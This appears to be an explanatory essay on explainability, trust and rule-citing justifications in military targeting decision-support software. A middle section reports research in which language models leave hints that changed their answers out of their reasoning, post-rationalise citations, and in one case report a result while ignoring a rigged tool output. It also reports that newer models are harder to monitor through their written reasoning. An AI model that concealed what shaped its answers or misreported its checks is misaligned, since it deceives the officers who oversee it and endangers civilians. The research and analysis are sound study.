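# Explainable AI, trust and accountability in military decision support

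## Military decision support and the rules that govern it

A military decision support system is software that gives people analysis or recommendations and leaves the decision to them. Armed forces use such systems to sort satellite images and intercepted signals, to plan routes and supplies, and increasingly to propose what to attack. In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also lists their use in deciding whom to detain and for how long, and in trying to predict an adversary's next move.

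Commanders used mathematical models long before AI. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) sorts the newer AI products by task. Some help with awareness, for instance by mapping friendly and enemy forces. Others help with planning, such as choosing artillery targets and pairing weapons with them, or with prediction, such as estimating whether a plan will succeed. Many commercial products do all three, which matters because descriptions and recommendations need different kinds of checking. An analyst can check the claim "This vehicle is an armoured fighting vehicle" against the picture. The recommendation "This is probably an enemy tank, and your best course is to hit it with long-range artillery" adds judgments about threat, weapons and timing to that claim.

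Speed is a large part of the appeal of AI in military decision support. In June, Tucker (2026) described a tool meant to provide it in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*. That same month, Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, relayed a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon had approved a new targeting doctrine in April that opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets.

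### Recommending a strike and carrying one out

Public argument about military AI has mostly concerned autonomous weapons rather than decision support. States have not agreed on a definition of these weapons. The US directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), counts a weapon as autonomous if, after someone switches it on, it can choose and attack targets with no more input from an operator. Weapons that an operator can override but does not have to direct also count, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The US categories therefore depend on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the machine is (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The directive may change. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum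 of June 5, 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that.

Decision support differs from an autonomous weapon in that a human must turn its output into action. The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska drew this distinction at a 2023 conference panel, which Woodcock (2023) summarised in *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction*. A missile that, once launched, searches an area for enemy radars and dives on the first one it detects is an autonomous weapon. Software that marks the same radar on a map and suggests a missile for it is decision support, because nothing happens until a person gives an order.

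The line between supporting a decision and making one is clear on paper but can be thin in practice. Arthur Holland Michel, who wrote the study that the ICRC commissioned, warns about systems that merge many analytical steps, each of which used to involve people, into one output. The person at the end can only approve or reject a finished plan, so the real choice becomes whether to trust the software. The ICRC calls this the "rubber stamp" trap. Calling a system "decision support" therefore doesn't establish that the human who made the decision had any grounds for it.

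### From the commander's request to the strike order

Recommendations from decision-support systems feed into a targeting process that armed forces already had. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) divides this process into six phases. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) gives a plainer American version, taken from the journalist Shashank Joshi. The two versions differ in detail but follow much the same sequence.

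The commander, meaning the person with authority to approve the use of force, starts by setting objectives and asking for options. Political leaders have already fixed some limits. In a NATO operation, for example, the alliance's governing council approves the broad sets of targets the commander may consider.

Intelligence staff then build a database that may hold thousands of possible targets. For each one, they try to establish what it is, where it is and what it does for the enemy. Staff also keep a no-strike list of places that law or policy protects, such as schools. Intelligence staff check the accuracy of their own material, while operations staff lead a separate check, called validation, of whether the target still serves the commander's objectives, whether an attack would comply with the law and the rules of engagement, and whether the sources are credible. In NATO's version, a board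 decides, chaired by the commander or a delegate and supported by intelligence, operations and legal staff.

A specialist called a weaponeer next matches targets with munitions, and staff estimate the harm to civilians nearby. Legal advisers tell the commander the legal consequences of each option. NATO wants them involved from the beginning, and they may ask for more intelligence before giving an opinion, but the commander remains responsible for targeting. The commander approves a prioritised list of targets, which is a formal order to the air, land and other component commands to attack them. Those commands then write orders for particular units, such as the air tasking order that sends aircraft out. The people carrying out the attack should still cancel or suspend it if they find that the target is not military. Afterwards, staff assess the damage and may recommend a second strike.

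Software can contribute at nearly every stage of targeting. The US military's Maven Smart System, for example, generates targets, matches munitions with them and assesses damage. The operator is the person who receives the software's recommendation and either acts on it or passes it on for approval. This might be an analyst with a list of candidate targets or an operations officer choosing between weapons. A single strike may involve several operators, and the commander may see only what they send up. According to Defense One, US policy still requires humans to select all targets.

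People can check more carefully when they have more time. Staff prepare what NATO calls deliberate targets in advance and take them through the full sequence. Dynamic targets appear or move during current operations, usually within the current 24-hour period, so staff must complete the same steps in less time. The head of US Central Command has said AI lets planners do hours or days of work in seconds, but the ICRC argues that slowing down is a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties.

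### Law, rules of engagement and doctrine

A recommendation to attack a target could cite the law of armed conflict, the rules of engagement or doctrine. The law ranks highest. Rules of engagement may narrow what the law allows but never widen it. Doctrine guides judgment within the limits the other two set.

States make the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, through treaties and through custom. It binds both states and individuals, and no commander can waive it. For the choice of targets it comes down mainly to these duties:

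- Distinction: attack only military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. A crew may bomb an ammunition depot but not the bakery across the road.
- Proportionality: do not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Destroying one parked truck would not justify bringing down an occupied apartment block.
- Precautions: do everything feasible to verify the target and to reduce civilian harm. Planners might check recent imagery of an arms factory and strike it at night, when the workers have gone home.

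Neil Davison of the ICRC said on the panel that Woodcock summarised that using software to detect the shape of a tank does not establish whether attacking that tank, at that moment, would be lawful. The software's output is a technical proxy, and a person has to make the legal judgment. The ICRC holds that the law requires this because only humans can comply with it or be held accountable for breaking it.

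Allies also disagree about what the law says. Under NATO's doctrine, a hospital that the enemy uses as a command post remains protected if it still treats patients. The United States entered a formal reservation against that passage because it holds that military use ends an object's protected status, whatever else the object is used for. Software that cited "distinction" to justify a strike on such a building would have to apply a particular interpretation of that principle, and the citation alone would not show which one.

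Rules of engagement are orders from a military authority stating when, where and how its forces may use force. The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), written by US military lawyers, describes them as the commander's tools for regulating force. Under a US Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction, the Secretary of Defense approves the standing rules and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs issues them. Commanders at every level then add rules for their own missions, and these rules must comply with the law and with their superiors' rules. Military lawyers usually draft the rules, according to Vestner (2021) in *Military Operations and Artificial Intelligence*, and soldiers often carry a simplified version on a card.

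Rules of engagement can be much stricter than the law. A government worried about public opinion might forbid a strike that would kill even one civilian, although proportionality would permit it. Cole, Drew and colleagues (2009) report in the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* that some states treat the rules as guidance and others as lawful commands. Members of a coalition may operate under different rules, so the same recommendation could be acceptable for one ally's aircraft and forbidden for another's. Most real rules are also secret, and almost everyone who reviewed the handbook's drafts thought they had to be. This secrecy limits who could check a citation to them.

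Doctrine is a force's published account of how it plans and fights. Vestner describes it as the institution's settled beliefs about what works. Senior military bodies issue it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), for example, was the American text on targeting before the reported revision of April 2026. Doctrine leaves commanders considerable freedom. According to the summary on The Black Vault's archive page for *Joint Publication (JP) 3-60, Joint Targeting*, the publication is not intended to stop commanders from carrying out a mission in the way they think most appropriate. Citing doctrine can therefore support the claim that a strike is sensible, but it cannot by itself make the strike permissible. However, doctrine often restates the law. Where NATO's targeting doctrine repeats the rule on proportionality, commanders have no discretion to depart from that rule,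 because it is law.

### The black box and the DARPA programme

Older decision support software applies rules that people wrote. If a programmer enters the rule "flag any vehicle that crosses this line after midnight", anyone with access can read it and see why the software flagged a truck. The ICRC considers these systems easier to predict and explain, but less useful for complicated situations that nobody could encode in advance.

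A machine learning system derives its criteria from examples instead of following rules that people wrote. Developers collect, say, thousands of images labelled "missile" or "not missile", and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs match the labels. The trained model then calculates how well a new image fits the patterns from training. In a large model, the criterion is spread across millions of numbers or more, and usually no single number stands for "has fins" or "sits on a launcher". People call such systems black boxes because an observer can see the inputs and outputs, but even the designers may be unable to say why one led to the other. Repeating the calculation doesn't help much, because a trained model can return the same answer every time without anyone knowing which features of the image produced it.

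The opacity of these models matters more because they fail in unpredictable ways. Probasco and colleagues give the example of software that identifies flooded buildings from the air. A model trained on pictures of Houston would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different, and users cannot always see that performance has dropped. In war, the enemy is also trying to fool the software. More recently, vendors have added large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and advertise them for tasks from analysing intelligence to drafting courses of action. Users can ask these models for reasons and get fluent answers, but this does not make the models easier to inspect.

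Explainable AI is research that tries to make such systems understandable to the people who use them. In the 1970s, MYCIN, a research program for diagnosing blood infections, could already list which of its hand-written rules had contributed to a diagnosis. Learned models have no such rules to list, and in 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched a programme to address this problem, according to TechTalks' *Inside DARPA’s effort to create explainable artificial intelligence* (2019). The research itself ran from 2017 to 2021, according to Clancey's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*.

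The managers of DARPA's Explainable AI programme wanted users to understand AI systems and to trust them "appropriately", which could mean trusting them less. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, divided the work into building models that are easier to explain, designing ways to present explanations, and studying the psychology of what makes an explanation effective. A slide by the programme's manager, Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, listed the questions a user would want to ask the system, including "Why did you do that?", "Why not something else?" and "When can I trust you?"

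### A recommendation that names its rules

A commander who has to approve a strike needs to know why the software proposed it and whether the rules allow it. Gunning's list has no question about the rules, and an explanation of the proposal does not establish that the strike is allowed. Even a perfect account of how a model recognised a tank would not show whether attacking the tank was legal.

One proposal is for the system to justify each recommendation as permitted by naming the rules applied and the facts said to satisfy them. If the software proposed a strike on a warehouse, it might cite the paragraph of the rules of engagement that authorises attacks on ammunition stores in that district. It would also list the supporting facts: an image from the previous morning that shows crates of shells, a search of the no-strike list that found no match, and an estimate that nobody lives within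 the blast radius.

This kind of explanation is attractive because officers and their lawyers already know how to read it. They don't need to understand a neural network to look up a paragraph, ask how old an image is, or object that a night watchman's family sleeps on the site. The ICRC asks for something close to this when it says that users must be able to understand and challenge a system's outputs. It might also reduce rubber-stamping, since people who are given reasons can disagree with them. But reading an explanation takes time. Jurriaan van Diggelen, a researcher on the panel that Woodcock summarised, warned that users without an explanation may follow advice blindly, but that users given too much explanation may have no time to consider it.

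The argument for the proposal depends on several premises. The software must apply the right rules correctly, and the reasons it displays must be reliably connected to its recommendation. The facts must be true and recent. Operators and commanders must use the justification to catch mistakes, not just for reassurance. And if a rule or a fact turns out to be wrong after people have died, someone must be held accountable, whether the officer who approved the strike or the people who wrote the rule and put it into the software.

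## What an explanation can show and what it cannot

An officer who asks for "explainable" software could want to know what happened inside the model, which inputs mattered, or which rules the software applied, or could just want a paragraph in plain English. Vendors can supply some of these far more easily than others, and each lets the officer check something different.

### Four explanations for one warehouse

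Suppose again that software proposes a strike on a warehouse because it may hold ammunition. The software has a drone image from the previous morning, an intercepted phone call and the rules of engagement for the district.

A causal account would describe the computation that produced the model's output. Engineers might report that a group of units inside the image model responds to stacked crates with rope handles, and that the score for "ammunition store" fell from 0.9 to 0.3 when they switched those units off. A reader could then judge whether the model had responded to something relevant and predict some of its mistakes, such as probably mislabelling a depot that keeps fruit in similar crates.

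Complete accounts of this kind have proved hard to get for large models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies the insides of neural networks, turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering during 2025, according to Smith in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Anthropic's team has made a similar change, as Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Cammarata is more hopeful in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, proposing as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Even if that is right, knowing what each neuron responds to would not by itself explain why one warehouse scored 0.9.

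Highlighting the inputs that most affected the output is much easier. On the drone image, this might be a heat map with bright patches over the crates and a parked lorry. An analyst could use it to catch a model that had relied on something irrelevant, such as the date stamp in the corner. But the map does not show how the model used what was in the bright patches. In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, Wood (2024) retells an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. Two heat maps of the same photograph of a dog looked almost alike, although one marked evidence that the animal was a Siberian husky and the other marked evidence that it was a transverse flute.

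A trace of the rules applied would be a log. It might record that the software loaded version 3 of rule 14(b), found the conditions "ammunition store" and "inside the district" to be true, found no match on the no-strike list, and returned "attack permitted with brigade approval". A lawyer could redo every step by hand and spot a condition that the software had evaluated wrongly. However, the log starts from the entry "ammunition store: true". If the image model got that wrong, the error carries into the result.

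Finally, a language model could write a rationale saying that the warehouse is a lawful target because the image shows crates of shells, the caller mentioned a delivery, and rule 14(b) allows attacks on ammunition stores. Anyone can check each reason against the image, the transcript and the rule. But the reader cannot tell from the text whether any of these reasons played a part in producing the recommendation.

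A justification that cites a rule might look the same on the screen whether it comes from a trace or a written rationale. In a trace, the cited rule determined the output, whereas a written rationale may cite a rule that had no effect on the output.

### Explanation, justification and traceability

An explanation describes how or why a system produced an output. It is faithful if it describes what actually produced the output. A justification gives reasons why the output is permitted or right, regardless of how the system produced it. Traceability is the ability to follow an output back to its data, rules, software version and human approvals.

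Any one of these can exist without the others. The engineers' finding about rope handles explains the recommendation without justifying the strike. A legal memo could justify the strike even if the software had picked the warehouse because of a bug. A complete log could record the image file, the software version and the major who approved the attack, and still not show why the image scored so highly or whether the rules allowed anyone to act on it.

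People often confuse explanation with justification. A commander who has already settled on a target may ask the legal adviser for a paragraph justifying it. The paragraph may be sound, but it played no part in the choice. Giving a justification afterwards need not be dishonest, since people often cannot report their own reasons. Wood observes that dog owners notice cues in their dogs' behaviour that they could not put into words, and that fighter pilots come to understand their aircraft in a similar way. If asked why they had acted, they would have to construct at least part of the answer afterwards.

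### The argument in five premises

Numbered for reference, the premises behind rule-citing justifications are:

1. The system applies the right rules correctly and cites the rules it applied.
2. People can rely on the reasons that the system states.
3. The facts in the justification are true and current.
4. People can check the justification in the time they have, and they adjust their reliance to what they find.
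5. The record makes it possible to place responsibility, and someone inspects it.

If all of this holds, trust in a recommendation rests on verification. This is calibrated trust, meaning that people rely on the system only as far as it is reliable in the case at hand. An officer with calibrated trust would accept the recommendation to strike the warehouse when the evidence is good and refuse it when the only image is three weeks old.

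The conclusion is only as strong as its weakest premise in the case at hand, because the premises depend on one another. A correctly applied rule doesn't help if a family moved into the warehouse last night, nor do accurate facts if nobody has time to read them.

The second premise is also ambiguous. Saying that people can rely on the stated reasons could mean that these reasons produced the recommendation, or only that they are good reasons for it. Experiments on language models give limited support to the first, stronger claim.

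### Does written reasoning report what produced the answer?

Many recent language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers usually test whether these steps are faithful by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint very probably caused the switch, so a faithful account would mention the hint.

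*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the early results. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues found that cues such as an alleged expert's suggestion changed models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so more detail does not mean that an account is more faithful.

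Young's own experiment covered 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions at undergraduate level or above, including some from graduate science, first without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer. Young excluded one hint, which only reordered the options, from the main analysis. With the other five, which were written, models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the reasoning had acknowledged the hint's influence. It judged that the reasoning had done so in about 70% of cases, from 40% for the worst model to 90% for the best. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge the hints more often.

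The type of hint made a large difference:

| What the hint claimed | Changed answers | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this was the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question listed this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
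| Someone had taken this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The two cues at the top of the table are common in a headquarters. For example, a staff officer might type that the general is sure the warehouse belongs to the enemy, or the file might still contain the software's own nomination of the same building from last week. If a targeting model behaved like the models in Young's test, these are the influences its written reasoning would leave out most often. A reviewer would badly want to know about them, because neither is evidence of what is in the warehouse.

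The gap was wider in the final answers, the part a busy operator is likely to read. A keyword search found some mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as the models suppressing what they had recognised. A more mundane interpretation is that final answers are short and present only the case for the chosen option. Under either interpretation, an operator who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

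The exact percentages change with the method. A second way of scoring the same cases, which began with a keyword search, put the overall rate at 83%. For the professor hint it gave 97%, while Claude Sonnet 4's scoring gave 54%. Much of the difference probably comes from what counts as acknowledgment, since a model can mention the professor and then present its conclusion as independent of the professor's opinion. DeepSeek-R1 also scored 75% in Young's test and 39% in Chen's, partly because Young worded the hints more explicitly. These percentages therefore cannot be applied to a military system. Across the different methods, though, models sometimes left an influence out of their explanations, and how often they did so depended on the model and the kind of influence.

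Some researchers think the hint test is unfair. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues, based on tests with three small models, that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. *Thought Branches* (2025) suggests that an unmentioned hint could push a model into an argument it would otherwise treat as flawed, or could slightly bias many small steps. The study separates these possibilities by restarting the model from different points in its reasoning and comparing the resulting answers. If the second explanation is right, every written step may have helped produce the answer, and the text is incomplete but not invented. This is a good point about measurement, but a reviewer reading the text still would not learn that the general's opinion had changed the answer.

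Newer models may make the problem worse. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that some training methods can give models more control over what they write. Although its measures are imperfect, OpenAI concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

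### Reading the model's internal activity

One response is to look inside the model instead of relying on what it writes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for this. As a language model works, it represents its current state as a long list of numbers. The tool uses one model to turn those numbers into an English description and a second model to turn the description back into numbers. Training rewards the pair when the reconstructed numbers match the originals, which pushes the description to carry information about the original model's state.

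In one test, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, although its instructions were to report results accurately. The English descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before running the tool and then relied on that figure. A separate technique for tracing influence through the network supported the same conclusion.

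Claude's answer was correct, but a reader would have been mistaken about where it came from. The same behaviour would be serious in a targeting system. An officer who sees "checked against the no-strike list: no match" assumes that the result came from the list. But if the model had already concluded that the building was not a school, it might report "no match" regardless of what the check returned.

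The tool's descriptions are also text from a language model, and their details are often false. For a passage about Korean royal history, a description might name a source that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims about the input stayed roughly flat during training. They advise reading for recurring themes and confirming anything important by another method. Anthropic now builds monitors on tools of this kind, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They suit investigations that last days better than decisions needed in minutes.

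### Citations attached after the fact

A citation can be correct without being faithful, even though it looks more reliable than a chain of thought because the reader can open the document. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the statement depended causally on the document. In the paper's example, a model answers from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then finds a document that supports the answer. The citation is correct but not faithful, because the document didn't affect the answer. In a worse version, the model cites a document merely because the word "Berlin" appears in it.

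A language model can cite a source that did not shape its statement, much as a commander might ask for a paragraph to justify a decision already made. Researchers call this post-rationalisation. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) warns that it makes answers look more credible than they are, because readers assume that the source shaped the statement.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, measured how often language models post-rationalise their citations. They studied systems in which a model answers questions using documents retrieved from a collection, and cites them. On questions drawn from Wikipedia, roughly one citation in seven was unfaithful. They also tested three versions of the model trained further with rewards for correct answers. Two post-rationalised about as often as the original model, and the third did so slightly more often.

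The one-in-seven figure comes from general-knowledge questions and from models that ran on free computing resources, so the rate for a system that cites rules of engagement could be higher or lower. The training result is more worrying, because the models were rewarded for correct answers but not for honest citations. A military buyer who scored a system only on how many of its proposed targets were genuine could likewise approve one that gives the wrong reasons for correct targets.

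Suppose a model was trained on years of old orders that allowed forces to attack any ammunition store. It therefore proposes attacking an ammunition warehouse in a town, then searches the current orders for the closest paragraph, which allows such attacks only outside towns. The citation is real, recent and about ammunition stores, so a hurried reader might not notice that the model followed the old rule.

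### When the true cause does not matter

Defenders of rule-citing justifications can reply that these problems do not make the justifications invalid. Anyone who can follow the steps of a mathematical proof can check them, and it makes no difference how its author arrived at the theorem. Similarly, whether a strike is lawful depends mainly on distinction, proportionality and precautions, whatever first drew attention to the target. If the cited paragraph is in force and covers the case, and the facts are true, the justification is sound even if the model picked the warehouse for an unrelated reason.

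This is a good reply, and it narrows what the second premise has to claim. Stated reasons can be useful without being faithful. But the comparison with a proof fails in one respect, because one further fact can easily overturn the case for a strike but not a valid proof.

The justification may leave out relevant rules or evidence even when every statement the officer sees is true. For example, the software may accurately quote Rule 14(b), which allows attacks on ammunition stores, but omit Rule 22, which requires a higher commander's approval for any strike within 500 metres of a clinic, when there is a clinic 300 metres away. It may also display three images of crates of shells but leave out a fourth, taken last, that shows mattresses and washing lines.

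Checking the displayed reasons would not reveal either omission. A reviewer would have to search the rules and the intelligence independently, which would take up much of the time the software was supposed to save. Faithfulness still matters here, because a model that selects a target first and generates reasons afterwards will tend to produce reasons that support the selection. Courts can accept one-sided briefs because the other side also has a lawyer. A targeting cell would need to assign someone to argue against the model's recommendation.

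An unfaithful justification is also a poor guide to what the system will do next. Suppose an operator checks twenty recommendations in a month. Each correctly cites ammunition, so the operator reasonably concludes that the software is good at finding it. In fact the software responds to lorries arriving at night, which in this district usually carry shells. When a relief agency begins to deliver food after dark to avoid the shelling, the software starts to recommend food stores as targets. The operator could not have expected this from the twenty justifications. If a faithful explanation had mentioned the lorries, someone might have asked whether lorries carrying other goods also arrive at night.

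So a justification can support a single strike without being faithful, provided that someone has looked for what it leaves out. But to trust the software in general, people need either a faithful explanation or a record of tests in conditions like the ones they face.

### Wood's case against relying on explanations

The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood would rely mostly on testing and training. Wood argues that explainability mainly helps the engineers who design military AI and find its faults, and does much less for the people who use it in the field. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI, and many military AI systems are simple enough to understand anyway. For opaque systems, users need to be able to predict when the system will work and when it will fail.

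Wood's model is the combat dog. Nobody can inspect a dog's reasons, yet a handler who has trained with the animal knows when it is likely to misbehave. An animal psychologist may understand dogs in general far better and still predict this one worse. Explaining the dog's behavior to a stranger doesn't help much either. Wood can distinguish several kinds of sniffing in his own dog, including a slightly faster, more frantic kind that means food is nearby. A stranger who was told this would still not know how fast the dog normally sniffs.

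Wood also thinks explanations can do harm. An explanation short enough to read in combat will leave out subtle factors, while a fuller one will require time and technical training that soldiers do not have. Armed forces might treat explainability as a formality and let poorly trained people operate the system. Wood points to the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser whose crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. He attributes this to failed teamwork between people and machines, which he thinks an explainable system would not have fixed.

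Much of Wood's argument is right, and the experiments on stated reasoning strengthen it, because an explanation that leaves out the real influence misleads anyone using it to predict what the system will do. But the comparison with a dog handler fits targeting software poorly. A handler sees within seconds whether the dog was right, and does so thousands of times, whereas staff may never learn after a strike whether the warehouse held shells. Vendors also update the software, officers rotate to new posts, and the commander who approves the strike may never have used the system. These conditions make it hard for anyone to get to know the software as well as a handler knows a dog.

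Predictability also doesn't show whether a particular recommendation is correct. If testing shows that a system is right 95% of the time, about ten of 200 recommendations will be wrong, and the commander has to decide whether a recommendation to target a particular warehouse is one of them. A skilled handler can narrow that down by recognising the situations in which the system tends to fail. But the legal duty to verify applies to each target and a good average does not discharge it, so the commander needs facts about the warehouse that somebody can check.

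Wood's argument is about explanations of why a machine behaved as it did. A justification that cites rules gives the commander a claim about the rules and the building, which a lawyer can test, so most of Wood's argument does not count against it. The worry about box-ticking still applies, and more strongly than it does to heat maps, because a paragraph number from the rules of engagement looks very much like legal clearance. Few officers would mistake a heat map for that.

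## How a system can cite rules for a recommendation

The rule number on an operator's screen may come from a program that tested the rule against the facts, from a language model that searched the orders for a suitable passage, or from a program that tested the rule against facts that a language model supplied. An officer can infer much more from some of these citations than from others.

### Rules written as logic

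In the 2000s Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, tried to turn the laws of war into something a machine could compute. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), researchers generally credit his group with the first implementation of ethical machine reasoning, software for autonomous weapons called the "ethical governor". Arkin, Ulam and Duncan presented a prototype in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (2009). Although the governor was meant to stop a weapon rather than advise a commander, the method carries over to decision support.

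The governor was a separate module that checked actions proposed by the rest of the robot's software. Its designers wrote every constraint in either propositional logic or deontic logic, which deals with what is forbidden, permitted or obligatory. If an action broke a prohibition or left an obligation unmet, the governor vetoed it. It then notified the planning software, which could look for another action, and alerted the operator to the constraint at issue.

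Arkin's governor cited rules for its refusals. Citing rules for an approval takes more, because one broken constraint is enough to explain a veto, but the engine has to check every constraint before it can permit anything. This solves part of the omission problem. An engine that tests every rule can't leave out the rule about clinics, as a written rationale can, provided someone has encoded it.

It is unclear whether any armed force has used the governor. In an earlier report on the architecture, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (2008), Arkin called its first steps "very preliminary". He later told the science writer Paul Hyman that the system would also send a message to military lawyers for review after an action. He said he had no idea whether the Pentagon meant to adopt it. The basic architecture found a second use in healthcare, where it monitored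 conversations between a patient with Parkinson's disease and a caregiver.

### A depot and four rules

An invented example shows what such an engine produces. A brigade's target database lists building D-17 as an ammunition depot, and the brigade's rules of engagement set four conditions for a strike:

1. Positive identification: at least two independent sources must identify the building as a military objective.
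2. Protected sites: the building must not be on the protected-sites list.
3. Age of observations: every source used under Rule 1 must be no more than 48 hours old.
4. Approval: the brigade commander may approve a strike if staff expect no more than five civilian deaths. Above five, the division commander must approve it.

A programmer could write these conditions as follows, where *b* is the building and *t* is the time of the decision:

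```
sources(b, t)   = number of independent sources that identified b
                  as military in the 48 hours before t
permitted(b, t) = sources(b, t) ≥ 2  AND  NOT listed(b, t)
approver(b, t)  = brigade if deaths(b, t) ≤ 5, otherwise division
```

At 09:00 on 14 May, the system holds these facts:

| Fact | Date and time | Age |
|---|---|---|
| The target database lists D-17 as a depot | 9 February | about 3 months |
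| An intercepted call has an enemy officer sending a lorry to D-17 for shells | 12 May, 21:15 | 35 h 45 min |
| A drone image shows soldiers unloading shells at D-17 | 13 May, 06:40 | 26 h 20 min |
| The protected-sites list has no entry for D-17 | 14 May, 06:00 | 3 h |
| Staff estimate three civilian deaths | 14 May, 07:30 | 1 h 30 min |

The derivation then runs like this:

1. The database entry is more than 48 hours old, so it does not count as a source.
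2. The call and the image are both recent enough and come from different sources. That makes two, so Rules 1 and 3 hold.
3. The protected-sites list has no entry for D-17, so Rule 2 holds.
4. Three expected deaths is within the limit of five, so under Rule 4 the brigade commander may approve.
5. The rules permit the strike. The call will pass the 48-hour limit at 21:15 that evening, and the permission ends with it.

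The operator might read:

> The rules permit a strike on D-17 if the brigade commander approves it before 21:15 on 14 May. Two independent sources satisfy Rule 1: the intercepted call of 12 May, 21:15, and the drone image of 13 May, 06:40. D-17 has no entry in the protected-sites list of 14 May, 06:00 (Rule 2). The oldest source used is 35 h 45 min old, within the 48 h limit (Rule 3). The estimate of three civilian deaths is within the brigade commander's limit of five (Rule 4). The target database entry of 9 February was too old to use.

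Suppose the call took place a day earlier, on 11 May. At 09:00 on 14 May it is 59 hours and 45 minutes old, so it no longer counts. Only the drone image is left, so Rule 1 fails and the engine returns "not permitted: one source, two required". The operator can also see that a fresh second source would change the answer. If the call keeps its original date and the casualty estimate rises from three to eight, the strike is still permitted, but the decision moves to the division commander.

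The engine's conclusion always follows from the encoded rules and the stored facts. The same inputs give the same answer every time, and the program actually tested every rule it cites.

As with any trace, a mistake about what the crates held would carry into the result. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) raises this objection to Arkin's governor, arguing that somebody or something has to classify the situation before any coded rule can apply, and that even people find this extremely hard in wars where fighters wear no uniforms. Rule 2 has a similar weakness, because a search that finds no entry for D-17 shows only that nobody has listed the building.

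The encoding can also be wrong. A programmer might take Rule 3 to mean that only the *newest* source must be under 48 hours old. With the call from 11 May, the newest source is still yesterday's drone image, so this version permits the strike that the correct version rejects. Both versions could put a tick beside Rule 3, so the officer would notice the mistake only if the display also gave the age of each source.

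### Finding a rule and writing a rationale

Encoding rules as logic is a lot of work, and someone has to redo it whenever the orders change. Retrieval-augmented generation avoids this. The software stores the rules of engagement as short passages. To justify a recommendation, it looks for the passages closest in meaning and gives them, along with the intelligence, to a language model, which writes a rationale with citations. The system can use new orders as soon as a clerk uploads them, and the model can handle wording that no programmer anticipated.

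For D-17, the model might write that two recent sources identify the building as an ammunition depot, as Rule 1 requires, and that the building is not on the protected-sites list, as Rule 2 requires. This would be more pleasant to read than the engine's output, but nothing forces the model to test Rule 3. The search may fail to return that rule, and even if the rule is returned, the model may miscalculate the age of the call or describe a call from 60 hours ago as recent.

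This design can guarantee only that the quotation is accurate. If the software copies the passage directly from the stored orders instead of letting the model retype it, the operator knows that the rule exists and which version of the orders contains it. The operator still does not know whether the rule applies, whether another rule overrides it, or whether it influenced the recommendation. The citation's value therefore depends largely on how accurately the model interprets the law, which several research groups have tried to measure.

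### Tests of what models know

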